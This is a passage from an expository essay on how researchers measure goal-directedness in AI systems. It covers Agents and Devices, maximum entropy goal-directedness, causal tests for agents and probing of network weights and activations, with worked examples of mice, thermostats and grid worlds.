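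But we also attribute goals for reasons other than prediction. The AI Alignment Forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* points out that we may want to know people's preferences in order to satisfy them. For that purpose, the smoker's wish to quit and her wish to smoke are very different, even if both lead us to predict that she will light another cigarette tonight.

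## Measuring goal-directedness by comparing predictions

To choose the frame that predicts best, we need a way to score predictions. Several researchers have proposed measures that compare how well a model of a goal-seeker and a model without a goal predict the same behaviour. The measures differ mainly in which models they compare.

### Agents against devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe a system either as an agent, by saying what it is trying to achieve, or as a device, by giving a rule that turns its inputs into outputs. We can describe any system either way, so they ask which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

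We seldom know in advance which goal or rule to try, so they average over many. Each candidate goal has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. M_g is the weighted average of the probabilities that the candidate goals give to the system's actions, and M_d is the same average for the candidate rules. If we start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

To turn a goal into predictions, they work out the best action for that goal in each situation. The model then predicts that the system will take a best action with probability 1 − ε and make a mistake with probability ε. Since the mistake rate is unknown, they average over values of ε too.

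They also discuss informal examples. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor description of a thrown stone because it does not explain why the path is a parabola. The thermostat is again a borderline case. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. It can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. A system can therefore be an agent in this sense without planning.

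### Ten moves on a grid

Suppose a creature lives on a grid of 100 cells, in 5 rows of 20. It starts halfway along a row and makes ten moves to the right, which take it to the last cell. One candidate goal is to reach that cell. If all 100 cells are equally likely goals, this one has a weight of 1/100. Suppose also that the agent model gives the best move a probability of 0.8 each time. Ignoring the small contribution of the other goals,

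M_g ≈ 1/100 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.00107

A device model that gives each of the four possible moves a probability of 1/4 does much worse:

M_d = (1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

The comparison favours the agent model by about 1,100 to 1. But the other model was very weak, because it still gave all four moves equal probability after the creature had gone right nine times.

The device models in *Agents and Devices* learn from earlier moves by tallying what the system did in each kind of situation. In our example the creature always faces an empty cell after moving right. The tally gives its first move a probability of 1/4, its second 2/5, its third 3/6, and so on up to 10/13 for the tenth. The product of these probabilities is 1/286, or about 0.0035. The odds now favour the device model by about 3 to 1, because "it keeps going right" is as good a description as "it is going to the last cell" and takes less information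 to state.

A bend in the route changes the result again. Suppose the creature follows a walled passage, moving right six times until it faces a wall and then up four times to the end. The agent model predicts these moves as well as before, but the tally starts with no data on what the creature does at a wall or after moving up. The probability the tally gives the moves falls to 1/6,720, and the comparison favours the agent model by about 7 to 1. New starting points would help the agent model further, since the penalty for naming the goal applies only once. Plasticity therefore counts as evidence for an agent, unless a short rule, such as "move towards the stronger smell", also works from every starting point.

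### Balloons and walls

Orseau and colleagues tested their formula on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The system was a yellow triangle, and the experimenter chose its moves. The agent models had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device models could react to what was in front of the triangle (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and to its last move, which makes 24 situations. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

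| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 moves | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 moves to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned when it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favours an agent by more than 900 to 1, and the roundabout route to the blue balloon by nearly 100,000 to 1. The triangle that took the roundabout route was less efficient, but it looks more like an agent because its longer, harder route supplied more evidence. The formula measures the strength of the evidence for a goal, not how well the system pursues it.

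For the random moves, the formula gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. But giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either model. The probability of a device is high only because the formula has no third option.

The triangle that turned at walls is a less convincing case. Orseau and colleagues write that someone might say it wants to avoid walls, but that it seems to lose its agency once we describe it by a simple rule. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the experiment never compared that goal with the rule.

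In another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. An agent model with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, against 64.5 for the device models, which gives odds of about a trillion to one in favour of a device. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal occasionally, the agent score for the same path fell to 30.3, and the odds became roughly 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

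A person was moving the triangle, as in Heider and Simmel's film. A probability close to 1 that the triangle is an agent therefore means that a goal describes its path well, not that anything in the triangle pursues that goal.

### When planning costs nothing

Orseau and colleagues also consider a more general version than the example with four balloons and 24 situations. Its candidates are all the goals and rules that a computer program can express. A program of L bits has a weight of 2^−L, so shorter programs count for more.

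In this version, the list of devices also includes any program that plans how to reach a goal, because such a program is itself a rule for turning inputs into outputs. If the planning part takes K bits, every agent model has a matching device model that is only about K bits longer. The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed about 2^K to 1, however long we watch. The agent description has this advantage only because the observer does not count the planner as part of its length.

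Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for the time they take to run. Planning is slow, so this heavily penalises programs that imitate an agent. But the penalty doesn't count the time the agent models spend planning, so nearly everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose penalising goals more heavily, for example by counting the length of each goal twice. Nothing about the observed system determines how large this penalty should be. They accept that their results depend on such choices, and call their definition relative and the resulting probability subjective. The starting weights matter less as evidence accumulates, but only for differences that the evidence can reveal.

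McGregor and colleagues show that every deterministic behaviour is uniquely best for some goal and beliefs. They describe this result as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", and present it as a challenge for this kind of test, which assumes that agents behave in some special way. But a goal tailored to every detail of the behaviour takes a long program to state, so it gets little weight. *Agents and Devices* can therefore avoid the triviality problem, but only because of these weights.

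### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use purely random choice as a simpler baseline. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict the system by assuming that it pursues a candidate utility function U than by using this baseline.

That requires a model of what pursuing U looks like. Assuming perfect choices would be too strict, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the system could have. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible, so that they assume nothing about the system except how well it does. In a Markov decision process these policies all belong to one family, called soft-optimal policies:

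π_β(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, calculated backwards from the last decision on the assumption that later choices are softened in the same way. The number β says how strongly the policy favours valuable actions. At 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. If β is negative, it favours bad actions. The score is

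MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

where |A| is the number of available actions and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. In words, we find the soft-optimal policy that predicts the system best, and subtract what random guessing would have achieved.

Suppose cheese lies to a mouse's left or right with equal probability, and the mouse turns towards it nine times in ten. Let cheese be worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting β is about 1.1, at which the soft-optimal policy also turns towards the cheese nine times in ten. With logarithms to base 2, which give the answer in bits,

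MEG = 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ −0.47 + 1 = 0.53

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that turned at random would score 0. In the paper's example, the mouse turns the right way eight times in ten and scores about 0.28 bits.

We can also read the score as odds. Over ten choices, nine of them correct, 0.53 bits per choice adds up to 5.3 bits, or odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of the goal over a coin-tosser. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because we chose β after seeing what the mouse did. If we average over all error rates from 0 to 1, as in *Agents and Devices*, the odds fall to about 9 to 1.

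A mouse that turns away from the cheese nine times in ten also scores 0.53, with a β of about −1.1. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the system's result was an accident, and a mouse is unlikely to avoid cheese this reliably by accident. They add that anyone who prefers a negative score can multiply by −1 whenever the system does worse than chance. The sign of β distinguishes the two mice only if we have already decided what counts as success. The same mouse can be described as seeking cheese or as being very bad at avoiding it, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair.

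### Computing the score

To compute MEG for a known utility function, MacDermott and colleagues choose a starting value of β, work out the soft-optimal policy, and compare its expected utility with the system's. They raise β if the system does better and lower it if the system does worse. The mouse in our example gets an average utility of 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1). The soft-optimal policy has an expected utility of 0 at β = 0, so β rises to about 1.1, where the policy's expected utility is also 0.8. The search cannot get stuck at a second-best value because predictive accuracy has only one peak.

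If we don't know what the system might be pursuing, we can choose a class of utility functions and take the highest score that any of them gets. For example, we could allow any utility function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. There are effectively only three, which favour getting the cheese, favour not getting it, or are indifferent. For larger classes, the algorithm represents the utility function by a neural network and adjusts its weights along with β. This search may get stuck, so it gives only a lower bound on the true score. Both algorithms require a way to try different policies in the system's environment, so a recording of the behaviour is not enough.

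MacDermott and colleagues prove four main properties:

- **Scale does not matter.** Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because β halves. If we simply set β to 1 instead, a mouse would look more goal-directed when we valued its cheese at 2 than when we valued it at 1.
- **The score has limits.** It is 0 for a system that chooses at random, and reaches its maximum, the sum of log |A| over all decisions, if the system follows the only best policy or the only worst one.
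- **Influence is necessary.** If nothing the system does can affect the utility, the score is 0.
- **Intermediate goals score at least as high as later ones.** Suppose a system's choices affect a later outcome T only through an earlier outcome S. Its score for the best-fitting utility function over S is then at least as high as for the best-fitting one over T.

Scores from different settings are hard to compare because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions. A mouse that is right nine times in ten scores about 5.3 bits over ten choices, which is more than a perfect mouse can score over five choices.

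The last property means we can find evidence of a long-term goal without watching a system for years, since a system that pursues one must also steer towards intermediate outcomes. For the same reason, a high score for an intermediate outcome cannot show that the system was pursuing it for its own sake.

### A walk along a cliff

The experiments use a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, while wind sometimes blows it an extra square upward. The reward is 10 for the goal square, -10 for a cliff square, and -1 for any other square.

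In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal region larger. The best policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 in natural logarithms over the whole run. With two, three and four squares along each edge, the best policies scored 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. An easier goal generally gives less evidence, because more policies would reach it by luck. When the algorithm searched for a utility function instead of using a given one, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the one for which its policy was optimal.

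In the other experiment, the agent made random moves with a probability that ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. As expected, the scores fell almost to zero as its behaviour became more random. But even at 0.1, the original reward scored only 2.4, while the utility function the algorithm found scored 26.1. A likely reason is that this agent is as likely to step off the cliff by mistake as to take a harmless detour. A soft-optimal policy makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward much less often than mistakes that lose little, so no value of β fits the agent well. The agent models in *Agents and Devices* include this agent's kind of mistake and would have fitted it better. How goal-directed an agent looks can therefore depend on what kind of mistakes the observer expects agents to make.

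Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure a policy's goal-directedness without specifying a particular goal. Their score is the ratio of the probabilities of getting that policy by two different methods, for example by finding a nearly optimal policy for a random reward function and by choosing a policy at random. They generated 10,000 decision processes, each with ten states and four actions, and trained classifiers to tell which method had produced a policy.

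The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed where it was. Each state had at least one action that led back to it, so a random policy would stay put in at least a quarter of the states on average. A policy that heads for a single rewarded state would stay put only there. This clue works less well for goals that a system has already reached. For example, a guard who stands still at each of ten doors may be doing what he intended.

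### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard object that such measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. They describe three cases in which random behaviour is as good as any other.

In one example, Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse wandering around a grid that contains no cheese. They argue that since no policy is better than another, wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese, and so any agent counts as directed towards anything outside its influence. MEG instead gives the mouse a score of 0, because it cannot affect whether it gets cheese. In a footnote, Rajcic and Søgaard accept this score but reply that 0 is also the highest available in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true only in the sense that none of them is goal-directed towards it at all.

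A hungry mouse searching the empty grid also scores 0, although it would have gone straight to any cheese it smelled. It is in the same position as the knight looking for the Grail. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not show that a system lacks it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes this clearer by reporting two numbers. One reflects how close the agent comes to the best attainable result, and the other, called "scope of agency", reflects how much confidence to place in the assessment.

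In the next case, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone cannot move, so random behaviour and optimal behaviour are again the same. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the theorem about influence may already cover this case. It does, because with only one action the maximum score is log 1, which is 0. The marble scores 0 for the same reason if we model it with one action in every state.

In the last case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on how we formalise the problem, since we could say that the mouse's choices lead to different states with the same utility. But MEG is 0 in that case too, because every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random way to achieve it is to choose at random. The score can be positive only if the utility also depends on something the mouse can change, such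 as how long the journey takes. If the mouse then reliably takes the slow route, it is reasonable to count that as evidence of a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a later measure might handle such cases better. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1, so a weak agent that does its best can still score 1. This addresses the worry about confusing goals with abilities better than MEG does. It helps less with the stone, which would perform the same whether it acted randomly or used its capabilities fully, leaving no scale between 0 and 1.

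### How finely to specify the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a harder objection, arguing that it is very difficult in general to tell a goal from a more detailed version of it. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat it now or only to stop being hungry.

We can sometimes tell them apart by giving the mouse a suitable choice. Suppose there are four doors, with cheddar behind one, brie behind another and nothing behind the other two. The mouse can smell what is behind each door. One mouse always chooses cheddar, and another chooses cheddar half the time and brie half the time. Their scores are as follows:

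| Candidate goal | Mouse that always chooses cheddar | Mouse that chooses either cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Any cheese | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Cheddar | 2 bits | 0.21 bits |

The more detailed goal fits the first mouse better and the second mouse worse, so MEG distinguishes them. If there were only cheddar behind the doors, MEG could not distinguish them, because no behaviour would fit one goal better than the other.

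MEG is less helpful if we let the algorithm choose the utility function. The property about intermediate goals applies here too, because knowing which cheese the mouse got also tells us whether it got any cheese. The best score for goals that distinguish kinds of cheese is therefore at least as high as the best score for goals that don't. The same holds if we go on to distinguish brands and individual pieces, so maximising the score never gives us a reason to stop adding distinctions. If we let the utility depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues recommend leaving actions out of the utility function, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative, but someone still has to decide which distinctions matter.

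### Two mice

In Rajcic and Søgaard's last behavioural case, two mice look for cheese in the same grid. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other does. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second must work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, so a diagram of their decisions contains a loop, which an ordinary causal model does not allow. Game theory offers ways to handle such loops, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness becomes intractable once agents influence one another.

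The loop itself is not a serious problem, because a mouse can react only to a move that the other has already made. If we use a separate variable for each mouse at each moment, the arrows run only from earlier moves to later ones, so they cannot form a loop. To score the first mouse, we can also treat the second as part of its environment, along with the walls and the wind. We then need to know only how the second would respond to different moves by the first, not the best strategy for both mice.

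Leaving out those responses would give the wrong answer. Suppose the first mouse starts in the wrong direction, waits for the second to follow, and then runs back to the cheese. The false start looks like a mistake if the model assumes that the second mouse ignores the first. A model that includes the second mouse's reaction shows that the false start helps the first mouse get the cheese, so it counts as evidence that the first mouse wants the cheese.

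The practical objection still stands, because MacDermott and colleagues need a way to try different policies in the environment, which here includes an animal that may learn from each trial. Nobody can run the necessary trials with two companies or two armies. MacDermott and colleagues also admit that their algorithms may be too slow for large problems even with a single agent. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can calculate the score in such cases, but not to doubt that a correct score exists.

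### A fact about the system, or about the fit?

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score measures only how well a model fits a system. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent model to change goals, the verdict on the triangle reversed, although the triangle's path stayed the same. But the score also depends on the system. If we keep the utility function and the soft-optimal policies fixed and replace the mouse that finds cheese nine times in ten with one that chooses by coin toss, the score drops from 0.53 to 0, whoever calculates it.

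*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends MEG in a similar way, arguing that it makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. This removes the vagueness from a goal attribution, but does not tell us which candidates to consider. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful if researchers apply them in suitable settings and state their assumptions. They would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence. That would avoid assuming a utility function, but measuring persistence also requires choices, as the heated room showed.

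The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of goal. Suppose we compare the thermostat that we checked at six temperatures, three below 20 °C and three above, with a broken one whose heater is always on. We can score the first for keeping its sensor close to 20 °C and the second for making the room as warm as possible. Both goals depend only on temperature, not on the devices' actions. Each goal predicts its device's heater setting at all six temperatures, so both devices get the maximum MEG score of 6 bits. MEG compares a goal's predictions only with random choice, so it can't lower the broken thermostat's score because the simple rule "always on" also predicts its behaviour.

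In a contest like the one in *Agents and Devices*, that rule can compete. Suppose we give equal weight to the two goals, and equal weight to two kinds of rule, one that ignores the temperature and one that distinguishes readings below 20 °C from readings above it. If each model learns from the earlier settings, the formula gives these results:

| | MEG score | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|
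| Working thermostat | 6 bits out of 6 | 0.68 |
| Heater stuck on | 6 bits out of 6 | 0.42 |

The second measure ranks the two devices as most people would, but only because the agent models learn one error rate for all temperatures, while the rule that fits the thermostat has to learn separately what happens below and above 20 °C. We could not learn from further readings in the same room whether the broken heater is pursuing warmth or is just always on, because both descriptions predict the same setting every time. Their predictions would differ if someone connected the switch to an air conditioner.

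## Testing for goals by intervention and by looking inside

No experiment on behaviour, such as connecting the broken heater's switch to an air conditioner, can separate two systems that respond alike to every change we could make. Take the program that controls a mouse in a corridor of three squares by listing every plan of two moves and carrying out the first one that ends at the cheese. A second program does no planning. It finds the cheese's position in a table and copies out the moves:

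| Where the cheese is | Moves |
|---|---|
| first square | left, left |
| second square | left, right |
| third square | right, right |

The two programs move the mouse identically. But a larger world, such as a grid of 100 squares that are each either open or walled, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts. A table that matched a planner in all of them would need more than 10³⁰ rows, while the planner could still fit on a page.

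### Behaviour or cognition

The AI safety researcher Adam Shimi has argued that goal-directedness is a property of behaviour, which would make the planner and the table equally goal-directed. The case for this view is that two systems that act alike in every situation also do the same good or harm. If we care about a system's goals because of what it will do, a difference that never affects its behaviour doesn't matter.

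Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that goal-directedness is a property of cognition, the process that selects the behaviour. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) summarise his account as a list of traits that includes planning and self-awareness. These traits concern how a system works as well as what it does, and the table has neither planning nor self-awareness.

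The two views suggest different ways of predicting what a system will do in new situations. Suppose someone adds a fourth square to the corridor, puts the cheese there and allows three moves. A planner given the new map will go right three times, but the table has no row for this case. Someone who had read the programs would have reason to expect this difference, while someone who had only watched the two mice in the old corridor would not. Shimi could answer that the programs' behaviour was never really the same, since they would always have acted differently in a longer corridor.

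If "behaviour" includes what a system would do in situations nobody has tried, the two views disagree only about a table that covers every possible situation, which nobody could build except for a very small world. Developers test real systems in some situations and use them in others, so a system's cognition is at least useful evidence about what it would do in situations they haven't tested.

However, a system that contains a planner may still fail to adapt. A planner with a fixed map of the old corridor would never look for cheese in the fourth square. It also matters whether the system's choices change when its actions start to have different results.

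### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

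Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The causal model has ordinary variables for the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. It also has a *mechanism variable* for how each of these works: the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice, and how often the cheese is on each side. The procedure for finding agents then has four steps:

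1. **Look for responses.** Hold every variable fixed except two, change one of them, and see whether the other changes. If the cheese is now on the left nine times in ten, the mouse's rule changes from right to left. The rule also changes if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.
2. **Separate ends from means.** Suppose the experimenter now tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it is. The mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese leads to nothing further in this model, so the response to the cheese cannot be explained in the same way.
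3. **Check that the response depends on the action's effects.** Suppose a gust of wind carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. Its rule no longer changes when the cheese moves.
4. **Label the variables.** The mouse's response to the cheese passed both checks. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as what the decision is for.

The mouse needs a chance to discover each change, so experimenters have to keep the new arrangement in place over many trials and record what the mouse does once it has finished learning. If they move the cheese in a single trial without any sign that it has moved, a mouse that goes the usual way has not failed the test.

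Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure labels everything correctly under five assumptions. One is that every agent maximises its utility under every arrangement the experimenters make. Another is that only decisions respond in ways that pass both checks. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure can find ideal agents among ordinary mechanisms, but it assumes rather than proves that anything that passes must be an agent.

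### The marble, the thermostat and the table

The marble fails the test. If a small lift at the bottom of the bowl carried whatever landed on it back up to the rim, the marble would still roll down.

The marble does respond if we reshape the bowl so that its lowest point is on the other side, but the third step shows that this response doesn't count as goal-directed. If someone catches the marble as soon as it moves and always puts it in the same place, it will still set off down the new slope, because the slope moves it regardless of where rolling leads. The test therefore solves the equilibrium problem without needing a threshold on a scale.

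According to Kenton and colleagues, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would keep its old rule if the heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, they hold that a neural network whose weights no longer change is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

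They regard this as an important insight into where simple systems get their goal-directedness. It also makes it very easy for something to count as an agent. A plumber who chose a rock to block a pipe would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber together pass the test, although only the plumber adapts. By contrast, the controller that tries each setting and keeps the better one would adapt to the altered heater without its designers' help.

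Whether the lookup table passes the test depends on how complete it is. If someone swaps the mouse's controls, so that "right" moves it left, the three-row table gives the same moves as before and the mouse misses the cheese. But we could add rows for swapped controls, for ice and for every other change the experimenters might make, and tell the program which one applies. The test uses only the results of interventions, so this longer table passes whenever a planner making the same choices does. In that respect the test is closer to Shimi's view than to Ngo's.

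A system still needs more than a good score on observed behaviour to pass the test. The heater stuck on "on", which got the highest possible score for maximum entropy goal-directedness, fails the test when someone connects its switch to an air conditioner.

### Which variables to include

MacDermott and colleagues object that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of model. In one of their examples, which has the same causal structure as the mouse on ice, the procedure finds an agent only if the model includes mechanism variables, even though the versions with and without them are essentially the same model. They avoid this problem by defining their own measure on ordinary causal models.

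One could reply that a model with no variable for the mouse's rule cannot represent a change in that rule, so failing to find an agent in the model is not evidence that there isn't one. This is a good reply, but we then need a reason to stop adding variables, or we will eventually include the thermostat's designers and the plumber.

The choice of variables also affects how many agents we find. Many learning systems have two parts: a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, and an actor, which follows the critic's predictions. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of such a system, but only one, which seeks reward, in a coarser model that leaves out the predictions. In the detailed model, the critic adapts when actions start to have different effects on the world, because its predictions would otherwise be wrong, while the actor responds directly only to the critic.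 Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

But they don't accept every description. Someone who models the actor as a plain mechanism could wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the world or its reward. The experiments would expose this mistake, because the actor's rule changes when the critic's predictions change.

A similar mistake can hide an undesirable goal. Some researchers worry that a content recommender will push people towards extreme opinions, because these make clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from past data about users. If recommendations changed people's opinions differently, the data would be different, and so would the predicted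 clicks and eventually the recommendations. The system would therefore still adapt to its influence on people, but a diagram of the proposal shows this only if it includes mechanism variables.

### Intentional interventions

Experiments of this kind are often impossible. Compagno and Zennaro (2026) show in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* that we can sometimes detect an agent from records alone if we know how the system works when nobody interferes with it.

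Suppose that in our causal model, the weather and a heater both affect a room's temperature, but neither affects the other. We check the room four times. The heater is on the three times the weather is bad and off the one time it isn't, so the room is always warm. Nothing in the model explains why the heater matches the weather. Either the model lacks an arrow from the weather to the heater, or someone has been adjusting the heater to keep the room warm.

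To describe the second possibility, Compagno and Zennaro use two copies of the causal model. One shows what would have happened without the agent, and the other shows what did happen. An *intentional intervention* sets a variable by a rule instead of giving it a fixed value:

X* = f(Y)

Here Y is the value the outcome would have had without the agent, and X* is the value the agent gives to the variable it controls. If the room would have been cold, the agent turns the heater on. The arrow runs only from the undisturbed copy to the actual one, so no cause works backwards.

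Compagno and Zennaro simulated 10,000 cases in which one coin toss determined the weather and another determined the heater's setting when nothing disturbed it. The weather and the setting were unrelated until the researchers added an agent, after which the setting depended on the weather.

This dependence shows that the agent responds to the expected temperature, but the test does not detect whether the agent succeeds in keeping the room warm. According to the simulation's equations, the agent switches the heater off whenever the room would have been warm without its help. In a quarter of cases, the weather is bad but the heater would have been on anyway, so the agent's action leaves the room cold. Without the agent, the room would also have been cold a quarter of the time. This result is compatible with Compagno and Zennaro's method, which deliberately allows for irrational agents.

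An ordinary thermostat would also make the heater's setting depend on the weather. If we leave the thermostat out of the causal model, we will detect something intervening from outside, and if we include it, nothing is left to explain. To use the method, we must therefore first decide what belongs to the system. The method also misses any agent that does exactly what would have happened anyway. Compagno and Zennaro compare this to the difference between a numb arm that falls and an arm someone lowers at the same speed.

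Once we know there is an agent, experiments can help us identify its aim. Smoking gives pleasure and leaves tar in the lungs, so records of someone smoking don't show which effect she is after. In Compagno and Zennaro's simulation, a smoker smokes only when she expects enough pleasure, which is about 60 per cent of the time. Removing the tar doesn't change how often she smokes, but removing the pleasure stops her smoking altogether.

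They assume the agent knows the true causal structure. A real smoker might keep smoking for some time before realising the pleasure had gone, just as the mouse needs several trials to learn the cheese has moved. The experiment also cannot settle whether a smoker who wants to quit should count her smoking as a mistake.

### Classifiers that look for goal-directedness

Looking inside a system might give us evidence with fewer experiments. Xu and Rivera made an early attempt at this with their classifiers. In small decision processes, they applied the classifiers to policies, which are still descriptions of behaviour. They used *activations* only in their experiments on language models. Activations are the numbers that a network's units produce in response to a particular input.

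They also tried a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger. They trained 50 policies on random rewards spread over all the states and 50 on sparse rewards, concentrated in 1 per cent of the states, which they expected to produce more far-sighted policies. Their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart.

To check what the classifiers had learned, Xu and Rivera took policies trained for the normal taxi job and changed 70 to 80 of the actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. A measure of goal-directedness should have rated these damaged policies lower, but the ratings stayed about the same. They accept this as evidence that the classifiers were not generalising properly.

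In the language-model experiment, the researchers further trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on mathematics problems. They based the training signal on every token (a word or part of a word) in a text for some copies, and on only one or ten random tokens for others. They then trained a classifier on activations from copies trained on one set of problems and tested it on copies trained on another. The classifier correctly ranked the new copies from the sparsest training signal to the densest.

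This result shows that activations can carry information about how a model was trained, but it is only weakly connected to goals. If only a few states of a decision process bring a reward, a policy may have to look many moves ahead to reach them, whereas a model that receives feedback on one random token still only has to predict that token. Xu and Rivera call their results inconclusive and say the classifier may be responding to features of the training method.

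### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals by probing a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clusters of points, but the clusters' positions and spread differed between tasks. They then trained classifiers, called probes, to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance once there were enough networks to give a reliable result. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, although they concede that the type of probe may explain the failure.

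Separating points is a very limited kind of goal, since the network's answers don't bring about any outcome in the world. The experiment is better understood as a test of whether probes can identify what a network has learned to do.

Even for that purpose, it matters how different the tasks were. If one straight line could separate the clusters in both tasks, the same network could perform both, and its weights need not show which one it had learned. If the tasks needed different lines, we could tell which one the network had learned from its answers on a few points. The weights determine those answers, so they would contain that information.

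A probe can still miss this information if a network has more than one layer. In the simplest case, a network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. The pairs (2, 3), (6, 1) and (−2, −3) all give 6x. Another task might require −6x, which the pairs (2, −3) and (−2, 3) give. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, neither a nor b alone shows which task a network has learned, and no linear probe can separate the two groups, although the product ab does. A non-linear probe could learn to compute this product, but with many weights it might need far more than 1,000 examples.

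In a larger network, we can also reorder the units in a hidden layer without changing what the network does, as long as we move their connections with them. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. Two networks trained separately may therefore have units in different positions that perform the same function, which makes it hard to compare their weights with a probe.

Most probes of language models, including language-model agents, avoid this problem by reading activations from a single network as its inputs change. Xu and Rivera's classifier compared several networks, but they were all copies of one model with a little further training, so their units probably still corresponded. Rajcic and Søgaard's experiment is good evidence that comparing raw weights can be a poor way to find what separately trained networks have in common, but weak evidence that goals can't be found in the activations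 of one network.

### One goal, many mechanisms

Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if systems with different internal structures can share it. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that pursuing cheese is multiply realisable, because two systems may pursue it by completely different means, and one system may contain several mechanisms for doing so. Similarly, an old thermostat uses a bending metal strip, while a modern one compares an electronic reading with a stored number. A probe trained to recognise bent metal would detect nothing in the modern thermostat.

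This is a strong objection to identifying a goal with any particular structure, but we can still look for the part that plays the same role in each device. In the old thermostat, we can turn the dial, which moves the electrical contact, and in the modern one we can change the stored number. If either change makes the room settle at 15 °C instead of 20 °C, we have found what sets the target.

Such an experiment is also better evidence than a successful probe, because a probe can show that information about a goal is present without showing that the system uses it. Suppose the modern thermostat shows its target on a screen. A probe could read the target from the screen perfectly, but changing the picture on the screen would not change the room's temperature.

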